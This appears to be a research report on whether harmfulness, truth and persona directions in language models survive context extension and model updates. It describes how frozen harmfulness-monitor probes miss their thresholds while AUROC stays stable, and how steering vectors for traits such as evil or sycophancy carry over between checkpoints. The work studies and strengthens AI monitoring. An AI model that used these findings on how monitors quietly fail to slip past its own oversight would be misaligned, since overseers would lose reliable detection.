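The main result is that doubling the context window rotated the final weights by about 31.5 degrees, and this angle hardly varied between 2,048 and 65,536 tokens. Each of these models was trained from the start at its own window length, so small early differences had time to grow. Their outputs differed almost as much as those of models trained from different random starting points (a divergence of 0.27 compared with 0.31). The 31.5 degrees therefore shouldn't be taken as the typical effect of extending a trained model,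 which starts from the original's finished weights. Its displacement begins at zero and depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The angle between weights also isn't the angle between concept directions, because many weight changes barely affect the hidden states and some small ones affect them a lot.

Bugaud also reports that doubling the context window changed the weights in orthogonal directions in two networks trained from different random starting points. This is little evidence of whether extension moves concepts consistently, because separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system.

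### Pulling hidden states back

If drift is a problem, one can train against it. Dong and colleagues' method, LongReD, adds two terms to the usual next-token loss:

L = L_long − α₁ Σ cos(h, h′) − α₂ Σ cos(h, h″)

Here h and h′ are the hidden states of the original and extended models for the same token of short text. The first sum runs over the last layer and the layers where attention has changed most, usually six in total. The second sum uses h″, the extended model's last-layer hidden state when it processes short text with position numbers that skip ahead, as if the text were spread over a long document. This sum is meant to carry short-text ability over to long inputs.

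Llama-3-8B extended to 32K tokens with LongReD kept 99.4% of the original model's average score on 17 short-text benchmarks, compared with 92.5% after ordinary training on long text. The data mix does not explain the difference, because ordinary training on LongReD's mix kept only 83%. Most of that loss came from collapsed scores on coding and two reading-comprehension tests. The model's RULER score was about the same as with LongReD.

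Dong and colleagues' distillation loss trains the extended model to match the original model's representations in the same coordinates, so it should help preserve concept directions. The size of this effect is unclear because they report benchmark scores for the distilled models, but not cosine similarities or probe results.

Their experiments also suggest that some of the movement is useful. Three changes that tied the extended model more closely to the original all weakened it on long text:

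| Change to LongReD | RULER score |
|---|---|
| None (six layers, 1,024-token texts, α₁ = 5) | 85.0 |
| Match all layers | 81.5 |
| Raise α₁ to 100 | 80.2 |
| Match texts of 8,192 tokens | 75.5 |

Dong and colleagues suspect that matching long passages disrupts the implicit information about position in hidden states. If so, an extended model must represent position somewhat differently from the original model. If that difference is the same for harmful and harmless text, the concept direction stays intact.

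In *LinearARD*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue against matching hidden states, because a hidden state sums up the results of attention and matching it corrects the attention pattern only indirectly. They instead train the extended model to preserve how similar each token's query is to the other tokens' queries in the last attention layer, and likewise for keys and values. With only 4.25 million training tokens, Llama-3-8B extended to 32K kept 94.2% of its short-text performance. With the same number of tokens, LongReD and ordinary training both scored near zero on RULER.

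The objective of Yang and colleagues does not protect an old probe from a rotation of the value vectors, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. LongReD penalises such a rotation. The two methods could therefore restore similar benchmark scores but differ greatly in how well a frozen probe still works.

### The same heads keep retrieving

Attention heads change their roles much less than one might expect from the hidden-state figures. The best evidence concerns retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the input into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model to repeat it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens for which the head attends most to that token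 in the input as the model generates it. Heads scoring above 0.1 count as retrieval heads, and only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

Wu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with a version extended to 80,000 tokens and found largely the same retrieval heads in both. Across the base models and variants they studied, retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 within a model family and below 0.1 between families. When they disabled the top retrieval heads in the 80K model, it began to produce made-up answers, whereas disabling random other heads made little difference.

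Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked the heads through a much longer extension. They extended the context window of Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, from 32K to 64K tokens, raising the rotary base from 500,000 to 2 million and training on 200 billion tokens. At several checkpoints they listed the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores.

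| Training interval (billions of tokens) | Top-30 heads in common | Rank correlation over heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 |

The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 30 would share about one. Six heads dropped off the list in the first tenth of training, and one or two in each later interval. This fits the early repair that Dong and colleagues saw. Each row compares neighbouring checkpoints, so the changes could add up, but at least 17 of the original 30 heads must still be on the final list. Over the same period, the number of retrieval heads and their average score rose. Liang and colleagues conclude that long-context training mainly strengthens heads that already exist.

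Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, reached a similar result with models of 0.6 billion parameters, trained first on 4,096-token sequences and then on 262,144-token ones. In the design with the most heads, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and all the earlier ones remained. In a design with half as many heads, the average stayed at 8.3, of which 8 were the same. But the rotary base in the layers that attend to the whole input stayed at 100 in both stages, so the experiment tests long-context training without rotary rescaling.

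Rescaling alone does not make the existing heads effective at long range. Gelberg and colleagues found that a model using YaRN without further training performs about as well as one given only as much of the input as fits in the original window.

### From the same heads to the same directions

A stable retrieval score does not show that a head's concept directions are stable. The score depends on where the head attends and which token the model then generates, not on the value and output matrices that determine what the head writes. If fine-tuning changed those matrices so that the head wrote the same information along a different vector, and later layers adapted, the score would stay the same, but a probe that reads the original vector could fail.

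Even when the heads are stable, a concept direction can rotate if some of them strengthen more than others, and Liang and colleagues found that retrieval scores rose. Retrieval heads copy text, but the heads that carry evidence of harmfulness or falsehood to the last token may be different, and may be more or less stable.

Some evidence suggests that training concentrates its changes where they would do little harm to concept directions. Huber and colleagues extended the context of a 1.1-billion-parameter model from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens while raising the RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000. They found structured changes in the query states, with some spans much more sensitive than others. Queries affect which tokens a head attends to, but not the vectors it copies from them.

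An experiment by Tokui and colleagues shows that adaptation also happens outside the attention blocks. They repeated long-context training with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head frozen. In the models with the widest heads, the average RULER score still rose by 7.4 points, and unfreezing the matrices added only another 2.3. In the models with the narrowest heads, frozen training brought no gain. Attention also became more concentrated during frozen training. Neither the matrices nor the angles had changed, so the cause must lie in the hidden states entering the heads or in the trainable normalisation that scales them. A head's inputs and outputs can therefore change while its weights stay fixed.

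Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, come closest to testing what the shared heads output. They extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8K to 32K tokens with a larger rotary base and fine-tuned its attention heads on question-answering tasks, using real data for some copies of the model and various kinds of synthetic data for others. Copies trained on synthetic data used many of the same retrieval heads as copies trained on real data but usually answered real questions less well. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the shared retrieval heads in the weaker copy with those from the copy trained on real data.

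Swapping the shared heads often changed the score a lot, so their outputs must have differed between the copies. On questions about multiple documents, the swap raised the score of a copy trained on symbolic data from 0.48 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.82 of the copy trained on real data. Swapping the same number of random heads gave 0.50. Swapping shared heads raised the score in 12 of 17 comparisons and lowered it in four, in one case from 0.29 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training had changed the earlier layers, so that the same heads received different representations.

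These results show that changes in directions can't simply be inferred from changes in heads, but the gains are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a direction. The weaker copy could use vectors computed by another model, which would be unlikely if the two had developed unrelated coordinates. The copies may differ mostly in which tokens their heads attended to, while the directions the heads wrote along remained largely compatible. However, both copies had already been extended, so the swaps compare them with each other and do not measure how far either had moved from the original model.

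## Frozen harmfulness probes on released models whose rotary settings changed

A more direct way to test a concept direction is to train a probe on one release of a model and apply it unchanged to the next. Shire and Kim (2026) did this for harmful requests in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Four of the pairs differ in their rotary settings, as does an extra pair they analysed separately. These pairs are natural experiments in which the companies changed the settings for their own purposes and changed other things at the same time.

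### How Shire and Kim tested the probes

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens. It was trained on 3,200 prompts, about half of them harmful, and another 800 were used to choose the layer and regularisation strength. The threshold was then set on separate benign prompts so that at most 1% of them scored at or above it. All of this used only the older model. The weights, layer and threshold were kept unchanged for the newer model, as were the means and standard deviations used to standardise the probe's inputs.

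A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 benign prompts depends on about ten of them, so its false-positive rate on new prompts can easily be a third above or below 1% by chance. To average out this noise, Shire and Kim randomly split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They also trained every probe with five random seeds.

The main measure is the monitor's false-positive rate on the newer model divided by its rate on the older one, using the same harmless prompts. A ratio of 2 or more counts as damage because the monitor flags at least twice as many harmless prompts. A ratio of 0.5 or less also counts, because a monitor that flags fewer harmless prompts usually misses more harmful ones.

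Two of the 16 pairs have results on two datasets of labelled prompts, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, so there are 18 headline results. The first nine mostly compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, and both models receive the prompt as raw text. The other nine mostly compare instruction-tuned models, which receive the prompt each in its own chat format.

The threshold failed in 11 of the 18 cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have kept all 18 probes, even under the criteria Duan proposed in 2026 for spotting outdated ones.

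### The pairs with new rotary settings

The first four rows of this table are the pairs whose rotary settings changed, and the last three are comparison pairs whose settings did not change. Detection is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags at the 1% threshold.

| Older → newer model | False-positive ratio, 1% threshold | False-positive ratio, 5% threshold | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
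| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 3.22 | 1.80 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.9163 → 0.9161 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 1.64 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.9814 → 0.9808 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.9776 → 0.9733 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.732 → 0.741 | 0.9777 → 0.9767 |
| Mistral-7B base → Instruct v0.1 (Aegis) | 17.4 | 5.17 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.9170 → 0.9112 |
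| Mistral-7B base → Instruct v0.1 (WildGuardMix) | 9.52 | 3.48 | 0.713 → 0.894 | 0.9704 → 0.9665 |
| Llama-3-8B base → Instruct (Aegis) | 2.40 | 1.78 | 0.420 → 0.541 | 0.9163 → 0.9211 |

The two Llama pairs are the clearest cases of context extension. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Meta lengthened the window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Inna432's *Update config.json* contains a copy of Llama 3.1's configuration file, including the rotary settings, which work much like YaRN. For heads with 128 dimensions, they leave the 29 fastest rotary pairs unchanged, slow the 29 slowest by a factor of 8, and slow the six in between by smaller factors.

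This change is tiny on short prompts. Over a distance of 50 tokens, no rotary pair's angle changes by more than 3 degrees. Even over 512 tokens, the longest input Shire and Kim gave the Llama base models, the largest change is 26 degrees. The new angles alone probably explain little of the shift in the probe's scores, so the retrained weights are the likelier cause.

The base pair's ratio of 3.22 surprised Shire and Kim. They had predicted that the false-positive rate would stay within about three times its target if the kind of update mattered more than the version number. Centred kernel alignment suggested that little had changed between the two models. This measure compares their hidden states on the same prompts and is 1 when they match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. At the layer where the models differed most, it was 0.993.

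The shift looks more or less serious depending on the threshold. At 5%, neither Llama pair meets the rule for damage. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more on the newer model than it already did by chance on the older one. For the Llama base pair, they detected such an excess at 5% but not at 1%, where the threshold is noisier.

Mistral AI made a much larger change to the angles. Its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists a window of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, no sliding-window attention, and a rotary base of 1 million. The old base was 10,000. Over 50 tokens, pair 16 turns 5 radians with the old base and 1.6 with the new one, so attention can change even within a single sentence. Dropping the sliding window matters less because short prompts never reached its 4,096-token limit.

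The monitor flagged 74% of harmful prompts on version 0.1 but only 37% on version 0.2, although its AUROC hardly changed. This is the only main result in which the monitor began to flag too few prompts.

Both Phi models already had a window of 128,000 tokens. Microsoft replaced the LongRoPE factors, so this pair tests new rotary settings without a longer window. The false-positive rate rose by 17% on ordinary benign prompts, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts as before on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. A monitor can therefore flag far more harmless requests of one kind while its average false-positive rate changes little.

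### Shifted and stretched scores

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be their values on the older model and μ₁ and σ₁ their values on the newer one. The two-moment model takes each old score x and maps it to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

The mapped scores have the new mean and spread but keep the shape of the old distribution. The fraction of them at or above the old threshold is the predicted false-positive rate, which can be compared with the measured rate.

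Before scoring the second group of pairs, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would match the measured ratio within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of cases. It did so in 90.5% of 63 cases (nine pairs at seven layers each). This figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate hardly changed in most of those cases. The model matched 17 of the 22 cases in which the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. A simpler version that allowed the mean to shift but kept the old spread matched only nine. Both versions use the newer language model's scores on the same prompts, so they can explain a change after an update but cannot predict it beforehand.

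If benign scores were normally distributed, a threshold with 1% of them at or above it would be 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising all scores by 0.48 standard deviations would then increase the share at or above the threshold to 3.22%, as in the Llama base pair, and lowering them by 0.94 would reduce it to 0.055%, as in the Mistral pair. These shifts of less than one standard deviation change the share so much because the threshold is far out in the tail.

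The harmful prompts' scores moved in the same direction. If they are also normally distributed, the drop in Mistral's detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5% means they fell by 0.98 of their own standard deviation, close to the 0.94 for benign prompts. This is consistent with both classes shifting together, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The Llama base pair may have changed differently. Its false-positive rate would also reach 3.22% if the mean stayed where it was and all scores spread out from it by 26%. Such a stretch doesn't change the order of the scores either, so it leaves the AUROC exactly as it was. The results at the 5% threshold help to tell the two apart:

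| Pair | Ratio at 5% if the scores only shifted | If they only stretched or shrank | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 2.43 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Llama's scores look mainly stretched and Mistral's mainly shifted. This diagnosis is rough because real scores are not exactly normal. In eight of the first nine headline results, Shire and Kim found a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. Still, the diagnosis suggests that subtracting a constant from every score may not repair a threshold.

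### Separating extension from everything else

Two of the older models have more than one successor, which allows a fairer comparison because the probe and threshold stay the same. For Llama-3-8B, the update to Llama 3.1, which included context extension, multiplied the false-positive rate by 3.22, while instruction tuning, which taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, multiplied it by 2.40.

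The result is the opposite when the starting model is Mistral-7B v0.1. Instruction tuning multiplied the false-positive rate by 17.4, while the update to the v0.2 base model, whose rotary base is a hundred times larger, multiplied it by 1.01 (range 0.89 to 1.19 over the random divisions). This extra pair is the best evidence in the study that a harmfulness threshold can survive a large change of angles. Both models in it are base models and were given the same raw text, so neither instruction tuning nor the chat format can have caused or hidden a change.

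The threshold worked better at some layers than at others. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by a factor of 2.89. On XSTest's safe prompts, the probe at layer 2 flagged 3.3 times as many as before, those at layers 4 and 6 flagged 35% and 11% more, and the one at layer 16 flagged the same number. If small differences in attention always grew from layer to layer, the later layers would have been affected most. Training may have taught the middle layers to compensate for the new angles, though one pair of models can't establish that. Shire and Kim also had to use a copy of the version 0.2 weights that members of the public had uploaded.

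The two base-model updates thus had opposite results, and the one that changed the angles more on short text did less damage. The training that accompanied the new angles probably matters more than the angles. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the family, describes long-context training of the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, in six stages on about 800 billion tokens. If the 8B model had similar training, its hidden states could have changed far more than in the 1-billion-token extensions that Dong and colleagues measured.

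But Meta's report also lists multilingual use as a new feature of the 3.1 base model. New training data could have changed how the model represents harmful requests even if the window had stayed at 8,192 tokens. The Instruct version also gained tool use, and its chat format now inserts a default system message before the user's text. The user's tokens can attend to the system message, so it can change their hidden states even if the weights are unchanged.

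The Instruct pair's result also depended on which tokens the probe used. Shire and Kim repeated the second group of tests with probes trained on the last token of the formatted prompt instead of the average over the user's message. The false-positive ratio for the Llama Instruct pair fell from 2.25 to 0.495, just low enough to count as damage in the other direction. The selection procedure chose the same layer and regularisation both times for this pair, so the switch to the last token is the likely cause. A result for averaged hidden states therefore may not apply to a direction estimated at the last token.

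The Mistral Instruct comparison is confounded by a second round of instruction tuning, because Mistral AI made Instruct v0.2 by tuning the version 0.2 base model, not by training Instruct v0.1 further. The first round had pushed many benign prompts above the base model's threshold. If the second round pushed them up less, a probe trained on Instruct v0.1 would give lower scores on Instruct v0.2, regardless of the change in rotary base. The near-perfect result for the two base models makes this explanation more plausible than a direct effect of the rotary angles, but it isn't conclusive because the two tests used different datasets, layers and prompt formats. Applying the version 0.1 base model's probe to both Instruct models, with the same prompt format, would help to settle the question.

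Microsoft's update also changed both the LongRoPE factors and the training data. According to Microsoft's *Phi 3.5 mini instruct*, the newer model received additional post-training data, which improved its multilingual ability, its reasoning and the quality of its longer conversations. The small change in the false-positive rate shows that this threshold survived the combined update, but the new LongRoPE factors could still have had an effect that the additional training cancelled.

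Probes also seem to degrade when the rotary settings stay the same. Instruction tuning that left the rotary angles unchanged multiplied the false-positive rate by 6.8 for Gemma-2-9B, 3.1 for OLMo-2-7B, 2.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.58 for Qwen2.5-7B. Later post-training steps had much less effect. In OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, a model built on Llama 3.1, four steps after the first round of instruction tuning changed the rate by factors between 0.78 and 1.06.

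In one experiment, Shire and Kim controlled the training themselves. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and they kept the rotary settings unchanged. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. Longer training did not make the damage worse with either dataset, so the number of training tokens alone does not reliably predict how far a threshold will move.

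The safety training shifted the average benign hidden state in a direction almost perpendicular to the probe's, with a cosine of about 0.04, but the shift was large enough that even this small component pushed many prompts over the threshold. Context extension could also disable a monitor through a change almost unrelated to harmfulness. Long documents contain much less material about refusing requests than a safety dataset does, which is a reason to expect less damage from extension. The Llama base pair shows that this expectation can fail when an extension comes with other changes.

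### Good ranking does not prove an unchanged direction

The stable AUROC values are good news for monitoring, but the concept direction may still have moved. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them to instruction-tuned successors and to successors trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. The difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, while the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

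Tsatsos also trained a new probe on each successor. For the models trained on a reasoning model's answers, the cosine between the old and new probes' weights was only 0.67 to 0.77. Some of that difference is noise, since two regularised probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree. The new probes ranked prompts better than the old ones in all eight comparisons, with AUROC higher by 0.006 to 0.033.

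If each class formed a round cloud of hidden states, a turn of 30 to 35 degrees would do little harm, because the old probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new one. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept more than that, 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so had no effect on the scores.

When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on the newer models, AUROC typically rose by only 0.002, so the old directions were still nearly as good for ranking. The old and new directions could still differ by a sizeable angle. The small gain also doesn't show whether the old vectors would still steer the newer models.

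## Harmfulness, truth and persona directions followed through training runs with a long-context stage

Checkpoints from a single training run isolate the effect of context extension better than pairs of released models. The last checkpoint before the long-context stage and the first one after it differ only by that stage, with no instruction tuning or change of chat format in between. Researchers have followed harmfulness, truth and persona directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. None of these studies was designed to measure the effect of context extension, so the relevant comparisons have to be picked out of their results.

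### Which checkpoints surround the extension

Olmo 3 7B's developers extended its context after pretraining and midtraining and released the result as the final base model, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) confirms. In this report's terms, the checkpoint at the end of midtraining is the original model and the final base model is the extended one.

The persona study has checkpoints at the start and end of the extension, after 6.03 trillion and 6.08 trillion tokens. The harmfulness study has two checkpoints inside the extension, at steps 1,000 and 10,000 of about 11,900 (4 billion and 42 billion of the stage's 50 billion tokens). But its last checkpoint before the extension is step 40,000 of midtraining, which ran for another 7,684 steps. Between that checkpoint and the first one inside the extension, the model therefore trained on about 16 billion tokens of midtraining and only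 4 billion of extension.

Step 1,000 is also late for observing the initial disturbance. In the Llama-3-8B extension that Dong and colleagues followed, short-text scores recovered within about 66 million tokens. Olmo 3 had processed more than 60 times as many by step 1,000. If the new rotary angles briefly scrambled a direction before training restored it, these checkpoints would not show the disruption.

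### Harmfulness turns most at supervised fine-tuning

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) tracks the harmfulness direction through 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the finished Instruct model. Maruyama and Pace, who ran the experiments, took harmful prompts from the seven most common categories of BeaverTails, a safety dataset sorted by type of harm, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They used 1,000 training prompts per category and computed the direction as a difference in means at layer 15, where it best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the Instruct model. They kept the same prompts and layer at every checkpoint, so sampling noise should explain little of the difference between directions from different checkpoints.

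They then computed the cosine between the directions from every pair of checkpoints. The results form three blocks:

- early and middle pretraining
- late pretraining through to the final base model
- the post-trained models

Cosine similarities between directions from different checkpoints are high within a block of training and drop at its borders. All of the context extension falls within the middle block, along with late pretraining and midtraining. The largest single rotation occurs between the final base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. This rotation appears in every category of harm and largely persists through later post-training.

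Maruyama and Pace released the directions and show the cosines as a heatmap, but they don't state the cosine across the context extension in their text. They do report that checkpoints closer together in training always had a higher cosine. The direction from step 40,000 of midtraining must then be closer to the final base model's direction than the one from step 900,000 of pretraining is, and even the step-900,000 direction belongs to the same block as the final one. So the extension turned the direction less than the whole stretch from late pretraining to the final base model did, though it could still have turned it appreciably.

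The seven categories also kept their positions relative to one another. At step 10,000 of the extension, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs were still close together, and the one for privacy violations still stood apart. This is weaker evidence that the directions stayed in place, because rotating the whole space would also preserve the angles between them. The lengths of the directions changed slightly at each change of stage, but much less than in early pretraining.

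Maruyama and Pace also measured how far the average hidden state of each class moved between neighbouring checkpoints, which matters more for a monitor with a frozen threshold. Most of the movement happened at a few points in training, and the harmful and harmless averages jumped at the same points. When both averages jump together, the change is mainly a shared shift, which leaves the direction intact but can push many harmless prompts over a threshold set before the jump. Maruyama and Pace do not name the context extension as one of these points, and they did not measure false-positive rates.

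### Why a high AUROC proves little here

Maruyama and Pace tested how well directions carry over between checkpoints by fixing the direction from one checkpoint and calculating its AUROC at all the others. Directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards (about 340 billion tokens) worked well on later checkpoints, including those after context extension and post-training. Directions from the post-trained models also worked on checkpoints as far back as about step 80,000.

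The test is too easy to pass for this to be strong evidence that harmfulness directions survive extension. Even the direction from the randomly initialised model, which can't have learned anything about harm, reached a high AUROC on late checkpoints. And when Maruyama and Pace estimated a new direction at each checkpoint, the AUROC was near its ceiling from the start of training. They suspect the probe was detecting particular words, since BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts differ in vocabulary as well as in harmfulness.

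The test also gets easier as training goes on, because examples of each class cluster more tightly and a direction far from the best one can still separate them. Suppose each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and the class means are 10σ apart. A direction with a cosine of only 0.3 to the best one still separates the means by 3σ, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. A control experiment with randomly assigned training labels fits this explanation. The average AUROC over 20 repetitions was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the results varied more at late checkpoints, where single runs could score very high or very low by luck.

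Maruyama and Pace tried to remove the verbal cues by having a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. This lowered the AUROC at early checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed close to 1 even in the untrained model, so some cues had survived the rewording.

On the reworded prompts, the AUROC also jumped at certain checkpoints, including those at the start of midtraining and at the start of the extension. This is the only sign in the study that the long-context stage affected harmfulness specifically, and Maruyama and Pace don't identify the cause. They estimated a new direction at each checkpoint, so a dip means that the direction learned from the training prompts transferred less well to the reworded ones. It doesn't show that an earlier direction had stopped working. The test sets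 were also small, at about 150 prompts per category. With 150 prompts in each class, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026 from sampling alone. Differences between neighbouring checkpoints should be more precise than that, because every checkpoint was tested on the same prompts.

The best-controlled test paired harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. On these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and the AUROC rose fairly steadily during training. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, high scores returned at early checkpoints, so the probe could use sentence form as well as vocabulary. A carried-over direction that passed the structure-matched test before and after context extension would be much better evidence than the cross-checkpoint results, which used the original test prompts.

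Steering partly avoids the problem of verbal cues, because the direction has to change what the model does. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of the Instruct model and measured how often it refused. Without steering, it refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Steering towards harmfulness raised refusals, in some cases to nearly all prompts, presumably because the model then treated the requests as more harmful. Steering away from harmfulness lowered refusals only modestly.

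Directions taken from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards had predictable effects and made few answers incoherent. They came from a model with an 8,192-token window and still worked in one with a 65,536-token window. Directions from post-trained checkpoints worked at lower strengths, but this advantage can't be attributed to the extension, because supervised fine-tuning rotated the direction more than the extension did.

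### Truth stays readable

For comparison, Maruyama and Pace repeated the AUROC analysis at layer 15 with a truth direction, using true and false statements about cities. The AUROC started lower than it had for harmfulness, rose during pretraining and did not dip when the training stage changed. If the long-context stage disturbed all concept directions equally, the truth AUROC should have dipped too. However, they think the contrast probably comes from the datasets, and they had no reworded or structure-matched test for truth.

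*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses a truth dataset with fewer cues for a probe to exploit. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer, such as whether a certain person served in the United States Army or the United States Marine Corps. The false answer is always true of someone else, so the answer's wording alone reveals little about whether the statement is true. Wu and Wei trained new probes on 20 base models from five families and measured each probe's error as 1 − AUROC. The error fell as they added labels in all five families, including in the two Olmo 3 models they tested, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters.

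The released Olmo 3 base models have already been through context extension, so a developer who collects labels can train a truth probe on an extended model. But results from the released models alone can't show whether the extension made truth harder to read or rotated the truth direction.

### Persona vectors and norm-scaled steering

Only the persona study has results from vectors extracted immediately before and after the context extension. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so they described a character called Alex with either the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. Another language model scored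 each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the trait and opposite continuations that passed both tests, averaged over the generated tokens.

To compare checkpoints fairly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the usual steering formula to

h → h + c μ v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the hidden states in the model being steered, measured at the last token of the prompt. The number c then gives the push as a fraction of a typical hidden state. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the state it changes.

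This norm-scaled steering matters because the length of hidden states varies a lot over training. If a later stage made them 20% longer, a fixed vector αv would be about 17% weaker relative to them, and a researcher might conclude that the direction had deteriorated. Scaling removes this effect, but it also means the experiment doesn't test whether a steering strength α tuned on the original model will suit the extended one.

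Adding a vector half as long as the hidden state might change the output whatever the vector's direction, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels. Both left the trait scores nearly unchanged, except for sycophancy, where they mostly lowered them. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

In the next table, each checkpoint is steered with its own newly extracted vector. The numbers are increases in the trait score, in points out of 100.

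| Persona | End of pretraining | End of midtraining (before extension) | Final base model (after extension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 19.0 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Sycophantic | 30.4 | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| Impolite | 32.0 | 42.2 | 38.1 |
| Humorous | 8.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

All four personas still had a working vector after the extension. The sycophantic vector's effect fell by more than half, but it had varied just as much during pretraining, going from 7 points at 210 billion tokens to 42 at 415 billion and 14 at 3 trillion. The measurements are noisy. In one experiment with the evil vector, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 27 points across answers. Each figure is based on 200 answers to 20 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 points if all answers are independent and 6 if answers to the same prompt always agree.

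### Using vectors from before the extension

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the vectors from each checkpoint to later models. The most direct test of whether a vector survives context extension is to steer the final base model with the vector from the end of midtraining, since only the extension separates the two checkpoints. They ran this test, but they report its result as part of an average over a group of checkpoints that also includes the end of pretraining.

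The post-trained models have separate results. They were all trained from the extended model, so a vector from before the extension has to still work after both the extension and post-training, while a vector from after the extension only has to still work after post-training. The difference between the two vectors' results estimates how much worse the older vector works. SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO is the model after further training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation).

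| Persona | Model steered | Vector from end of pretraining | Vector from end of midtraining | Vector from after extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | SFT | 19.3 | 12.4 | 24.0 |
| Evil | DPO | 9.8 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| Sycophantic | SFT | 10.6 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Sycophantic | DPO | 13.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Impolite | SFT | 36.4 | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| Impolite | DPO | 13.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Humorous | SFT | 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
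| Humorous | DPO | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Average | | 13.4 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

The vectors from just before the extension had 87% of the average effect of those from after it, and all eight of their effects were statistically significant. The ratio varied by trait. For evil, the older vector was 52% to 60% as strong as the newer one, and in the final Instruct model it was 70% as strong (7.9 points against 11.3). For impoliteness, the older vector was stronger, by 9 points in the SFT model.

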